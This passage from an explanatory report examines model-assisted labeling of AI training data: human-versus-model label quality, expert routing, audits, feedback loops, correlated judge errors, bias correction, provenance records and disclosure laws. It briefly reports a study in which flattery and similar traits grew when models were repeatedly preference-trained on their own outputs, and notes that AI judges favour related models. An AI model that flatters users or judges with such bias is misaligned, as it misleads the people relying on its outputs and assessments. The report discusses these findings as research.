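The developers ran several ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed. In the first cycle, filtering the data with language models and no human examples raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Adding similar gold examples to the models' prompts raised the score 0.9 points above plain model labeling.

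The gap was wider after eight cycles. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 72.2. These are the scores after filtering:

| Who guided the filtering | Pairs that passed | Passed pairs plus rejected pairs with labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| People and models | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Models alone | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Reversing rejected labels helped a lot when people had guided the filtering but hardly at all when they hadn't, presumably because models without that guidance often rejected correct labels.

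Another ablation makes it harder to credit the gain to the annotators' own judgment. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score was 72.1 when annotators also had model-written tags and guidelines, and 74.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. Most of the gain from human checking therefore appeared only when people had tools and model help. The data samples alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, more than the 0.4 points gained from unassisted labeling.

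The developers also had annotators work first on objective, uncontroversial pairs and discard those they couldn't decide, which is almost the opposite of sending hard cases to experts. The developers were not paying for experts, so they relied on models with search tools for specialist questions beyond the annotators' knowledge. These choices probably made the labels more consistent, but the gold set is less informative about preferences on which people differ.

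Newer models might need less human guidance. The full set of labeling models, used directly as a judge, averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about the same as the finished 8-billion-parameter reward model. That set included stronger models that were added only in the project's final stage.

### Choosing which preferences people should label

Skywork used people's labels mainly to guide models. Other researchers have tried to find the particular pairs on which a person's answer would help most. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels every pair first, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels. For each pair, they calculate a margin:

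margin = score of the response the model chose − score of the other response

A large positive margin suggests that the label is right. A margin near or below zero means that the label conflicts with what the reward model learned from the rest of the data, so people check pairs from this end of the range. The program automatically reverses labels with the lowest margins, where the conflict is strongest. The next reward model trains on the human labels and the confident model labels, but not on many of the uncertain pairs in between.

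On one dataset of chatbot conversations, GPT-4o's labels agreed with people's 74.7% of the time. After people labeled 6% of the pairs, the reward model reached 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people labeled 7% of the pairs. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less.

Finding the right pairs was not enough by itself. In an ablation on the conversations, five rounds without human labels left accuracy almost unchanged, at 75.7%. Five rounds with human labels but no special weighting reached only 75.8%, because the model's many wrong labels outweighed them. When the researchers repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out doubtful model labels, accuracy reached 87.7%.

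Language models trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than models trained on all-human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to removing noisy human labels. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparison, so the advantage may partly reflect that model's preferences. Some of the labels treated as noise may also have been minority opinions.

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out how to divide a budget between asking people for the true answer and asking them to choose between two model outputs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing which two responses to put side by side, but a language model made all the judgments, so the results don't show how much human judgments would have added.

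In October, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, built on *Hybrid Preferences*, an earlier system by Miranda and colleagues that learns which pairs to send to people and which to a model. Ding and colleagues also ask whose preferences the model predicts badly. A small model estimates the probability p that a given person prefers the first response, and three stronger models give an average estimate of q. The expected squared error of the small model's estimate is then:

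q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

If the small model is uncertain (p = 0.5), the result is 0.25 whatever the stronger models predict. If it is confident (p = 0.9) but the stronger models favor the other answer (q = 0.3), the result is 0.57. So this rule can send a confident answer to a person before an uncertain one.

The researchers tested it on invented people with synthetic preferences, buying true labels for 20% of the pairs. In the table, from one of their datasets, 100 would mean that every label was perfect:

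| How they chose the pairs | Average person | Worst-predicted tenth of people |
|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 |
| Small model's uncertainty | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| Disagreement among the stronger models | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| Expected error | 90.4 | 87.5 |

Choosing pairs by the small model's uncertainty was no better than choosing at random for the people whose preferences it predicted worst. It often made wrong predictions about them with low uncertainty. The stronger models may predict real people's preferences less accurately than those of invented people, so the advantage of the expected-error rule could be smaller in practice.

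### Matching items to experts

When an item needs an expert, someone still has to choose which one. Vendors publish little about how they do this. The obvious method is to tag each item by subject and send it to someone with the matching qualification, but the tag may not reflect what makes the item difficult. A model may tag the landlord emails as "writing" when the hard part is checking whether the cited law exists.

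A vendor with past results can instead learn which models or non-expert annotators do well on which items. Candès and colleagues describe a router that does this. They warn against choosing a source by accuracy alone, because if a source is always right but always reports high uncertainty, every item it receives will still go to an expert. Their router therefore learns to keep the number of expert labels low while staying within the permitted error.

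### Errors among the confident items

Suppose a vendor has 10,000 items. A model labels the 8,000 it is most confident about, with 95% accuracy, and people label the other 2,000, also with 95% accuracy:

| | Items | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled by the model | 8,000 | 400 |
| Labeled by people | 2,000 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 |

The total error rate is 5%, which may be acceptable, but four fifths of the errors are in the items that nobody reviews. If the vendor hires better experts for the other 2,000 items and they make no mistakes, the total error rate falls only to 4%.

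Wayfair's test has the same pattern. Because Lyu and colleagues counted human decisions as correct, all the measured errors were in the automated decisions, 22% of which were wrong. Both versions of the model failed on about 294 photos, and the router passed 139 of them without human review.

A random audit can measure these errors. If people check 1,000 of the 8,000 confident items, they should find about 50 wrong labels. The 95% margin of error is:

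1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 1.35 percentage points

So the vendor can conclude that between 3.65% and 6.35% of the confident labels are wrong, or roughly 290 to 510 labels. A same-sized audit would be just as precise for 8 million confident items, so a large project needs to check a much smaller share of its items. But the vendor corrects only the 50 errors found in the sample, and can easily miss a problem in a small subject. If 2% of the confident items are about tenancy law, the sample will contain about 20 of them, and a 20% error rate there would produce only about four mistakes.

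Auditors should not see the model's label before choosing their own. Even then, their mistakes can make the model's error rate look too high. If the model and the auditors each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 9.5% of items. Someone has to settle those disagreements before the vendor can report an error rate.

Published systems often check much less. Xu and colleagues test the high-confidence end of their data with under 0.1% of the pairs. In a dataset of 100,000, that is fewer than 100 pairs, enough to detect that the model gets the task badly wrong but not to tell a 3% error rate from a 7% one. Skywork's developers did compare a sample of their second-stage decisions with people's judgments, and people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept. If that rate holds for all 26 million pairs, people would disagree with about 3.6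 million labels, though some of those disagreements would be matters of taste.

### Experts who see only hard cases

The calculation above is optimistic because it uses 95% as people's accuracy on the items that are difficult for the model. If they are 85% accurate on those items, they make 300 errors instead of 100, and the total error rate rises to 7%.

At Wayfair, the photos that went to people were very different from the rest. The direct version of the model was right on only 40% of them, and the reasoning version on 34%. Both versions often failed on subjective rules, such as whether the product is the main focus of the picture, but they never both failed on the same objective rule. Reviewers sometimes disagree about these cases too. An expert who reviews such photos spends much of the day on questions that the guidelines don't settle, and may need clearer rules more than extra time.

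Measures of speed and accuracy that ignore difficulty will underrate an expert who gets mostly hard items. Pay per item also becomes unfair if the rate was set when most items were easy.

The selection may also change how experts judge. In Wayfair's queue, a reviewer who assumed the model was wrong would be right more than half the time. The same habit would cause errors on ordinary items, where most of the model's labels are correct. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Skywork's developers measured whether reviewers develop this habit.

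Mixing confident items into the experts' queue would help with both problems. In the example with 10,000 items, the vendor could add the 1,000 audit items to the 2,000 hard ones without marking which is which. A third of the experts' work would then be ordinary cases, and the experts wouldn't know they were doing an audit.

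## Effects on trained models and measurements, and how to correct them

Developers use finished labels to train the next model and to measure things such as model accuracy or the frequency of harmful responses. Errors that annotators accepted from model suggestions affect both uses. The same errors can also reappear in later suggestions, because the next model often produces those suggestions.

### The feedback loop

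Suppose a model labels too many responses "harmful", and call the excess over what unassisted people would say its bias. If annotators adopt a share a of their labels from the model, the assisted labels have a times that bias. The next model learns this bias and adds some distortion d of its own during training:

new bias = a × old bias + d

After many rounds, the bias settles at d / (1 − a), where a is the share of labels that people adopt from the model. If d is 3 percentage points, the final bias is 6 points when a is 50%, 10 points at 70% and 30 points at 90%, so the few labels that people still decide for themselves affect it greatly.

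Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit of the same form. When each round adds m labels from people and k labels from the current model, the bias can't exceed (m + k) / m times the error that one round of training adds. Their example shows where d comes from. A model sees photos of health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, and two thirds of the training labels are "nurse". If the model always gives the most likely label, it tags every photo "nurse". If it picked labels at random in the same proportions as the training data, the share of "nurse" labels would stay at two thirds.

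Pre-labeling normally shows the most likely label. If annotators adopted the suggestion 70% of the time, 90% of these photos would end up labeled "nurse" (70% plus two thirds of the other 30%), even though every suggestion looked reasonable.

Researchers knew a version of this problem from self-training, in which a model learns from its own guesses on unlabeled data. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls it "confirmation bias" when a network overfits to its own wrong guesses. One remedy was to include a minimum number of human-labeled examples in every training batch. With 500 labeled images in a standard collection, a batch of 100 would otherwise contain only one labeled image.

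Recent experiments suggest that repeatedly training models on earlier models' output amplifies their traits less than many people feared. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models a trait such as flattery or superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on text from the one before. When every generation started from the original model, the trait usually stayed level or faded. In tests with free-form documents, it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs.

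Preference training was the exception. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and always marked the newest model's response as better than the original model's. The trait reliably grew when they kept updating the same model, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly did not grow when they restarted from the original model each time. The experiments used fairly small open models and involved no people. Still, a developer that keeps updating one model on preferences that the model proposed and annotators mostly accepted is closer to the first, riskier setup.

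### Errors that more annotators don't remove

Adding annotators can't remove errors that come from a shared suggestion, as the error formula from Amin and colleagues showed. For k labels that each have variance V and whose errors have correlation ρ, the variance part of that formula becomes:

variance of the average = (V / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose V is 0.25, as for a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly split. With independent errors, the average of ten labels has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and the average of a hundred has one of 5. If a shared suggestion raises the correlation to 0.5, the standard errors are 37 and 36 points, so ninety more annotators barely reduce the error.

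If the errors in k labels have an average correlation of ρ, the labels are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated this number for nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

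By a rough estimate, panels of people provided the equivalent of about twice as many independent votes on the same items. Those people hadn't seen a common suggestion, and seeing one would probably have removed much of this advantage.

Stronger models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on preference pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten votes from weaker open models was equivalent to 3.75 independent judges but was right on only 60% of pairs, compared with 93% for the majority vote of the three stronger models.

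Counting several votes on the same item as separate evidence overstates certainty. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether judges significantly favored one side. On one type of task, the result was significant in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, but in 52% when they counted each pair once. A developer that counts five assisted labels per item as five independent observations makes the same mistake.

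Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for others. Models weaker than the judge looked more accurate than they were, especially those from the same provider, because shared mistakes counted as correct. Models better than the judge lost points where they were right and it was wrong. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found a related bias: judges favor models trained on data from the judge or a related model. Model labels that people have accepted can have the same effect, as the inflated F1 scores in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues showed.

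### When model labels help a reward model

Model labels can still be worth having, because there can be so many more of them. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, trained a reward model on a dataset of preference pairs, keeping the existing labels, which they treat as human, for only 5% of the pairs. Another model labeled the rest. The table shows how often the trained reward model picked the preferred response on new pairs:

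| Labeling model's agreement with human labels | Trained on human labels only | Trained on human and model labels together |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% |
| 50% (random weights) | 66% | 55% |

Adding model labels helped when they were fairly accurate and did harm when they weren't. The accuracy needed will differ between projects. For example, a mediocre labeling model would help less in a project that started with more human labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, too, the gains from model labels were much larger when human-checked examples guided the models.

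One model estimate of a group's average opinion can match several people's ratings. But Amin and colleagues also found that turning on a model's reasoning mode could make its estimates worse, apparently because the model began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say. People also did better than models in a test of sensitivity to how one group's judgments differ from others'.

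### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

Labels with high overall accuracy can still produce a wrong measurement if the errors are concentrated in one part of the data. Suppose a developer compares two chatbots using 1,000 responses from each, and 30% of each chatbot's responses are harmful. The labels for chatbot A are all correct, but 200 of chatbot B's harmless responses are labeled harmful, perhaps because the labeling model tends to mark blunt responses as harmful. The labels are 90% accurate overall, but the measured rate of harmful responses is 50% for B and 30% for A.

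*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The intervals accounted for random error but not for bias, so a larger dataset would only have narrowed them around a wrong estimate.

Labels from recent models can also bias measurements. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, had models label how speakers expressed solidarity with migrants. GPT-5 matched human labels about as well as people matched each other. But trends calculated from the raw model labels overstated solidarity based on shared belonging, whereas compassion was the most common form in the human labels. Combining several models helped little because their errors were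 correlated. A statistical correction using a human-labeled sample came closer to the human pattern.

### What a person's answer adds

An assisted label reflects the annotator's own judgment to the extent that it adds information about the item beyond the model's suggestion. We can call this added information the label's independent human content. An annotator who always accepts the suggestion adds none, even if every label is correct. An annotator who changes answers at random also adds none, so counting changes isn't enough to measure it.

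A second person who never sees the suggestion provides a test. If the annotator's answer helps predict what that person will say, beyond what the suggestion already predicts, it contains some human judgment. In terms of entropy:

independent human content = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, A)

Here S is the model's suggestion, A is the annotator's answer, and Y is the second person's unassisted answer. H(Y | S) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once S is known.

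Take invented figures for responses that a model labeled "harmful":

| Annotator's answer | Share of answers | Second person also says "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted: "harmful" | 70% | 85% |
| Unassisted: "safe" | 30% | 35% |
| Assisted: kept "harmful" | 95% | 73% |
| Assisted: changed to "safe" | 5% | 20% |

Overall, the second person says "harmful" 70% of the time, so the uncertainty about their answer is 0.88 bits. Knowing an unassisted annotator's answer reduces this by 0.17 bits, and knowing an assisted annotator's reduces it by 0.04. An assisted label therefore carries about a quarter as much independent information as an unassisted one.

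Only a sixth of the disagreements remained (5% compared with 30%), but these were the clearer cases, and the second person usually agreed with them.

To collect such figures, the vendor withholds the model's suggestion on a random share of items. The model still labels these items, but the software stores its answers without showing them. A second person labels some of these items, and some where the first annotator saw the suggestion, without seeing the model's answer or the first annotator's. If the budget allows only one person per item, the vendor can still compare how often annotators disagree with the model when they see its answer and when they don't.

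The comparison with unassisted labels is essential. On an easy task where people and the model nearly always agree, even a careful unassisted label adds little to the model's suggestion, so a low figure for assisted labels is no cause for concern.

### Correcting an average

The same random blind sample can correct a measurement. Suppose assisted labels put 60% of all items in some category. On a random sample, people who see no suggestions put 50% in the category, while the assisted labels for those same items say 58%. The suggestions seem to have added 8 points, so the corrected estimate is:

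60% + (50% − 58%) = 52%

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this approach for combining many predictions with a few trusted measurements. It works no matter how biased the assisted labels are, because the sample measures the bias. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but not invalid. But the predictions must be independent of the sample. If the developer tunes the suggesting model on the blind labels, its predictions will fit those items better than the rest, and the correction will be too small.

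Precision depends mainly on the size of the blind sample and on how often the two labels differ. In the example, suppose 12% of items are in the category only according to the assisted labels and 4% only according to the blind ones. The variance of the difference is 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.154. With 400 blind items from a large project, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.154 / 400) = 3.8 percentage points

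The true unassisted figure is therefore probably between 48% and 56%. Increasing the number of blind labels from 400 to 1,600 would reduce the margin of error to 1.9 points, but adding another million assisted labels would barely change the current margin. The 400 blind labels alone would give a margin of 4.9 points, and it would take about 650 blind labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate without using assisted labels.

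If the two labels differed on 40% of items, the corrected estimate would have a margin of 6.2 points, worse than the blind labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight λ:

estimate = blind share + λ × (assisted share of all items − assisted share of the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the assisted labels, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction. The method chooses the λ that minimizes variance. In the original example this is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 51.4% with a margin of 3.6 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many trusted labels a project needs.

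Kohli cites a proof that no correction of this kind can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Developers of the strongest models often have no more capable judge to use.

### Choosing the blind sample

The correction assumes that the gap in the sample matches the average gap across all items. That assumption can fail if vendors check only the difficult items, as they are tempted to do. Suppose the model's suggestions add 24 points on the fifth of items where it has low confidence and 4 points on the rest, which averages to the 8 points in the example. A vendor that checked only the low-confidence items would subtract 24 points instead of 8 and report 36%.

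It can still check difficult items more often, as long as it chooses at random within each group and knows the probability for every item. Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues proposed and Kostikova and colleagues used, gives each item a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the blind label from the model's label and other information, π is the item's probability of being in the blind sample, and Y is the blind label. R is 1 for items in the sample and 0 for the rest. Selected items that had a low chance of selection get more weight because each represents many others. If some items have no chance of selection, no sampled item can represent them.

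The blind labels may contain errors too. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have ordinary annotators label the sample and an expert label some of the same items. They use the expert's labels to correct the annotators' labels, and then correct the model's. In simulations, this reduced the error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided the annotators' labels were informative. The expert must also label some items on which the annotators agreed. Many vendors send experts only the items on which annotators disagree, so the experts would miss mistakes the annotators share.

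The correction also moves the estimate toward what unassisted people say. On factual questions where the model is more accurate than ordinary annotators, this would bring back the annotators' mistakes, so the blind sample should come from experts. If people in the blind sample secretly use the same chatbot, the gap will look smaller than it is.

### Why individual labels stay wrong

The developer can tell from the corrected estimate of 52% that too many items are in the category, but not which ones. Changing 8% of the labels at random would fix the total but add new errors. The formula for corrected values can likewise give the right average without giving the right labels. Suppose ten items have a predicted label of 1, unassisted people would give all ten a 0, and one of them is in the blind sample, with π = 0.1. Its corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9, which isn't a possible label.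 The other nine keep the value 1. The average of the ten is exactly 0, which is correct, but each individual value is wrong.

Training labels can contain errors even when an average needs no correction, because the errors can cancel out, as they did for one of the models Kotte tested.

Training can nevertheless use the correction, because each step of training depends on an average. The developer computes the gradient, the direction in which a batch of examples would move the model, and averages it over the batch. Frankel and colleagues describe earlier methods that correct this average much as PPI++ corrects a percentage:

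gradient = human labels + λ × (model labels on other items − model labels on the human-labeled items)

Each term stands for the average gradient from those labels. This removes the labeling model's bias on average, but the number of human labels sets a limit on precision that additional model labels can't overcome. Frankel and colleagues therefore accept some bias in exchange for less noise. When there are many model labels, the best weight for the human correction is approximately:

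a = B² / (B² + S / n)

B is the size of the labeling model's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the noise in each human label that the model labels can't explain. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the weight on the human labels is 0.5 when there are 100 of them and 0.9 when there are 900. The fewer human labels a developer has, the more it makes sense to rely on a good labeling model.

In the reward-model experiment, the unbiased correction scored 72%, 71%, 70% and 66% with the four labeling models, ordered from best to worst. The new method scored 76%, 78%, 73% and 71%. The worst labeling model had random weights, so its labels contain no information about preferences and can't explain the 5-point gain over human labels alone. Some of the advantage must come from another effect of the training method, or from chance.

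For most items, the corrected model still learns from the original labels, including the wrong ones. The human sample helps offset errors that follow a pattern it can reveal, but people have to redo the labels to fix them. Breaking the blind sample down by subject or type of suggestion shows where the gap is largest and relabeling would help most.

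## Recording whether a label is human, model-assisted or model-generated

A developer can group labels by type of suggestion only if someone recorded what the annotator saw. This can be stored in a provenance record, which is data kept with a label about who or what produced it and how. Many datasets instead have only the word "human" for the whole collection.

### What "human annotation" can include

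The annotation protocol for *Skywork-Reward-V2* allows a lot of model help. Annotators must use a search engine to check facts, and they have a language model run code to see whether it works. They can also consult chatbots, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The developers call the result "human annotation" because the protocol forbids relying entirely on models and makes the annotator responsible for the final judgment.

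This definition requires annotators to take responsibility for a label, but not to reach it independently. An annotator who reads both responses, forms an opinion and looks up one date has followed the protocol. An annotator who asks a chatbot which response is better, skims both and agrees has probably followed it too.

Some annotators also started with a model's assessment. To save time, the developers had models mark individual responses to objective questions as correct or incorrect in advance. Annotators still read the responses "in general", but they had little left to decide if one was marked correct and the other incorrect. About 75% of the pairs counted as objective, and annotators worked on those first, so many of the "human" labels may have started with a model's assessment.

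The effort and pay behind each label also varied, and the word "human" doesn't show these differences. A pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label and cost between 10 and 70 cents. Some of the researchers labeled pairs themselves, without pay.

The developers later had the human-checked pairs labeled again by other methods. People without language models matched the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. A combination of models and human curation matched them on 87% and 77%. The original annotators were allowed to use models, so in some of the objective pairs where unassisted people disagreed with the original label, the original annotator may have followed a model's mistake. The original and unassisted labels would carry the same tag, though they differ on about one objective pair in five.

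Other projects define their terms differently. NVIDIA's vendors prohibited language models for HelpSteer3, so its human feedback should be unassisted. Classifiers proposed the "human-verified" image labels in Open Images because, as Kuznetsova and colleagues point out, nobody could learn and remember all 19,794 classes. In Meta's Llama 3 data, the model may have rewritten an "edited" response on an annotator's instructions. In the report on Apriel, the "annotator" is itself a model. A developer who merges such datasets and keeps only the word "human" can no longer tell these kinds of data apart.

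### Source fields in Open Images

Open Images records the source of each label. According to Google's *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes), Object Segmentations, Visual Relationships*, every box has a "Source" field, which is "xclick" if an annotator drew the box with four clicks and "activemil" if an algorithm proposed the box and a person accepted it. Google also published the positions of the four clicks for drawn boxes in the training set.

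Google's Open Images dataset records whether each image label came from the company's own annotators, users of its Crowdsource app, or a machine. It also gives each label a confidence value, which is 1 if people confirmed that the object is present, 0 if they confirmed that it is absent, and usually a fraction of at least 0.5 if only a machine labeled the image.

Recording each label's source matters in Google's *Open Images Dataset V6* because most of the labels are machine-generated. The training images have 164.8 million machine-generated labels and 34.1 million human-verified ones, which make up about 17% of the total. Google warns that the machine labels have a "substantial false positive rate", while human verification removes nearly all false positives. With the source field, a user can exclude the machine labels, give them less weight, or measure how much they help.

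However, the file doesn't record how many people voted, how their votes split, or which classifier proposed the label. A confidence of 1 can represent one trained employee's answer on an easy class, the majority of three employees on a hard one, or the majority of seven app users.

A recorded source can also be correct for one question about a label and misleading for another. For the toilets mislabeled "bidet", "xclick" correctly records that a person drew the box, but a classifier had suggested the name. A user who took "xclick" to mean that the whole label was unassisted would wrongly trust the name. Provenance therefore has to be recorded for each question, not just for each item.

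Google's masks have the most detailed records. Each mask comes with the box the annotator started from and, where available, every corrective click, marked as inside or outside the object. Researchers can use the clicks to reconstruct much of what the annotator contributed.

### Drafts and reviews at Meta

Meta saves both the model's draft and the annotator's revision, which is the nearest equivalent for written answers. According to Wang and colleagues, the system also tags each piece of feedback on a submission as coming from a model reviewer, an auditor or a researcher.

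Meta can compare the two versions to find sentences that nobody changed, but it can't tell whether the annotator checked them or whether a chatbot wrote the new ones. The records are also internal, so people outside Meta who use a model trained on the data never see them.

Wang and colleagues saw a general need for systems that distinguish human labels from those of different model versions. They mention one, MEGAnno+, which worked only inside Jupyter, a programming notebook, and did not cover the whole process.

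### Documentation for whole datasets

Most documentation standards describe a dataset as a whole, not its individual labels. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a list of questions for dataset creators to answer in writing. The questions cover who collected the data, how they were paid and, if a model inferred some of the data, such as a person's age, whether anyone verified it.

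Data cards, which Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson introduced at Google in 2022, are shorter and more structured. The template has separate options for machine-generated labels and for labels from experts, contractors or crowd workers, and creators can choose more than one. None of these options clearly covers model-assisted labels.

Croissant, a format that the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, lets software read such descriptions. Its optional responsible-AI fields include the annotation protocol, the number of annotations per item, annotators' demographics and any machine annotation tools. A search engine could use these fields to find datasets whose creators report using machine annotation tools.

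Dataset-level documentation takes little work to produce and helps a buyer decide what to ask, but it doesn't identify which labels were model-assisted. Suppose a datasheet gives the share of model-assisted labels as 60% in a set of 100,000. A developer who wants only unassisted labels can't pick out the other 40,000, so they must keep or discard the whole set. Croissant can describe a column that records each label's source, like the one in Open Images, but only if the dataset's creators recorded that information.

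### A minimal provenance record

A useful record can be short. The entries below are invented, for an annotator choosing between the two landlord emails:

| Field | Entry | What a later user can test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which email is better? | Whether the help concerned this question or another one |
| Model and version | Model M, version 3.2, prompt 7 | Whether one version led to unusual labels |
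| What the screen showed | "B is better", and a note that the law cited in A does not exist | Whether verdicts sway people more than evidence does |
| When it appeared | After the first answer | Whether the first answer is unassisted |
| Answer before | A | How often people agree with the model on their own |
| Answer after | B | How often they switch, and whether switching helps |
| Time spent | 70 seconds before the suggestion, 25 after | Whether the person could have read the emails |
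| Outside tools | Search engine (annotator's own report) | Whether reported use of other tools changes the answers |
| Reviewer | Model R, version 2; accepted; no human review | Whether anyone independent checked the label |
| Routing reason | Random audit, 5% chance of selection | Whether the item is typical, and how much weight to give it |

The record contains two labels. A is what the person preferred without a suggestion, and B is what they preferred after learning that the cited law was invented. A developer would need A to measure how easily an invented citation fools readers, and B to train a reward model to prefer accurate emails.

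Recording the model version helps when the developer later discovers a fault in the model. If version 3.2 turns out to favor long emails, the developer can find and recheck every label that annotators assigned with its suggestions in view. Without the version record, the developer would have to recheck the whole dataset or accept the fault.

Annotation time is informative mainly when it is very short. Two emails of 120 words each take about a minute to read at 240 words per minute, so someone who chooses between them after 10 seconds can have read only about a sixth of the text at that speed. A long time is weak evidence of careful reading, since the annotator may have taken a break.

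The routing field should include the probability of selection, which the developer needs to correct an average with a blind sample. It should also include the reason the item was selected. Labels from a queue of difficult items will differ from the model's more often than ordinary labels do, and a user who didn't know about the queue might conclude that the model was poor.

Storing these facts is better than storing a category such as "human" or "model-assisted", because users can then apply their own definitions. Under Skywork's rules the final B would count as human annotation, while HelpSteer3's ban on language models would exclude it. If the annotator gave no first answer, the record should contain "not asked", since a blank could also mean the software lost the answer.

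### What the law requires

Neither of the two main disclosure laws requires developers to report which labels are model-assisted. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty took effect. Under the Commission's timetable, enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

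Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data that the company created, or had others create, to train a model directly on another model's outputs. This includes AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The company must state whether it used such data and what kind, name any models on the market that generated it, and give information about any other models that did, including its own. The section doesn't cover using AI "to clean or enrich data", and the Commission gives a machine-written description of an image as an example of enrichment.

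Human labels come under section 2.6, "Other sources of data", which mentions datasets "labelled by humans commissioned by the provider". For these, the company only has to answer yes or no and write a description. A company that instead buys a third party's existing private dataset has to name it only if its use is publicly known.

A company could report model-assisted labels in more than one place on the form. A model-drafted landlord email that an annotator barely changed looks like synthetic data, because the new model would train mostly on another model's text. A preselected "B is better" that an annotator accepted looks more like a human label. The company could also argue that the suggestion merely enriched the data, and leave the model out of its description. The form has special rules for synthetic data that third parties made or published, but none for how much a person must change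 a model's output before it stops being synthetic.

Even a careful answer wouldn't show how many labels were model-assisted, because companies don't have to disclose the mix of sources. For text, they choose one of three size ranges for the entire training set, and the middle range is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Commission designed the form largely for people with legal rights in the data, such as copyright holders, who need to know the mix of sources less than researchers studying label quality do.

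Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems released since 2022. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists 12 topics for a "high-level summary" of the datasets. Developers must disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data and for what purpose, and for labeled datasets they must describe the "types of labels used". The law counts testing and validation as training, so it also covers labels used to evaluate a model.

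Developers must disclose whether they used "synthetic data generation", which the law defines as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. A model's draft of an email arguably fits that definition, but a model's suggested choice between two existing emails fits much less well. This matters little in practice because the law requires only a single yes or no for the whole system. A developer that has already answered yes because of other data need not add anything about model-assisted labels. It can also list "preferences" as a type of label without specifying who or what expressed them.

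The published disclosures are vague. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" and, in a separate sentence, synthetic data. A model's draft edited by a person could belong to either category. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets.

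Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to challenge even these requirements, arguing that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard arguments on November 18 but had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law remains in force for now. It sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's unfair competition law.

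### Why records are missing or wrong

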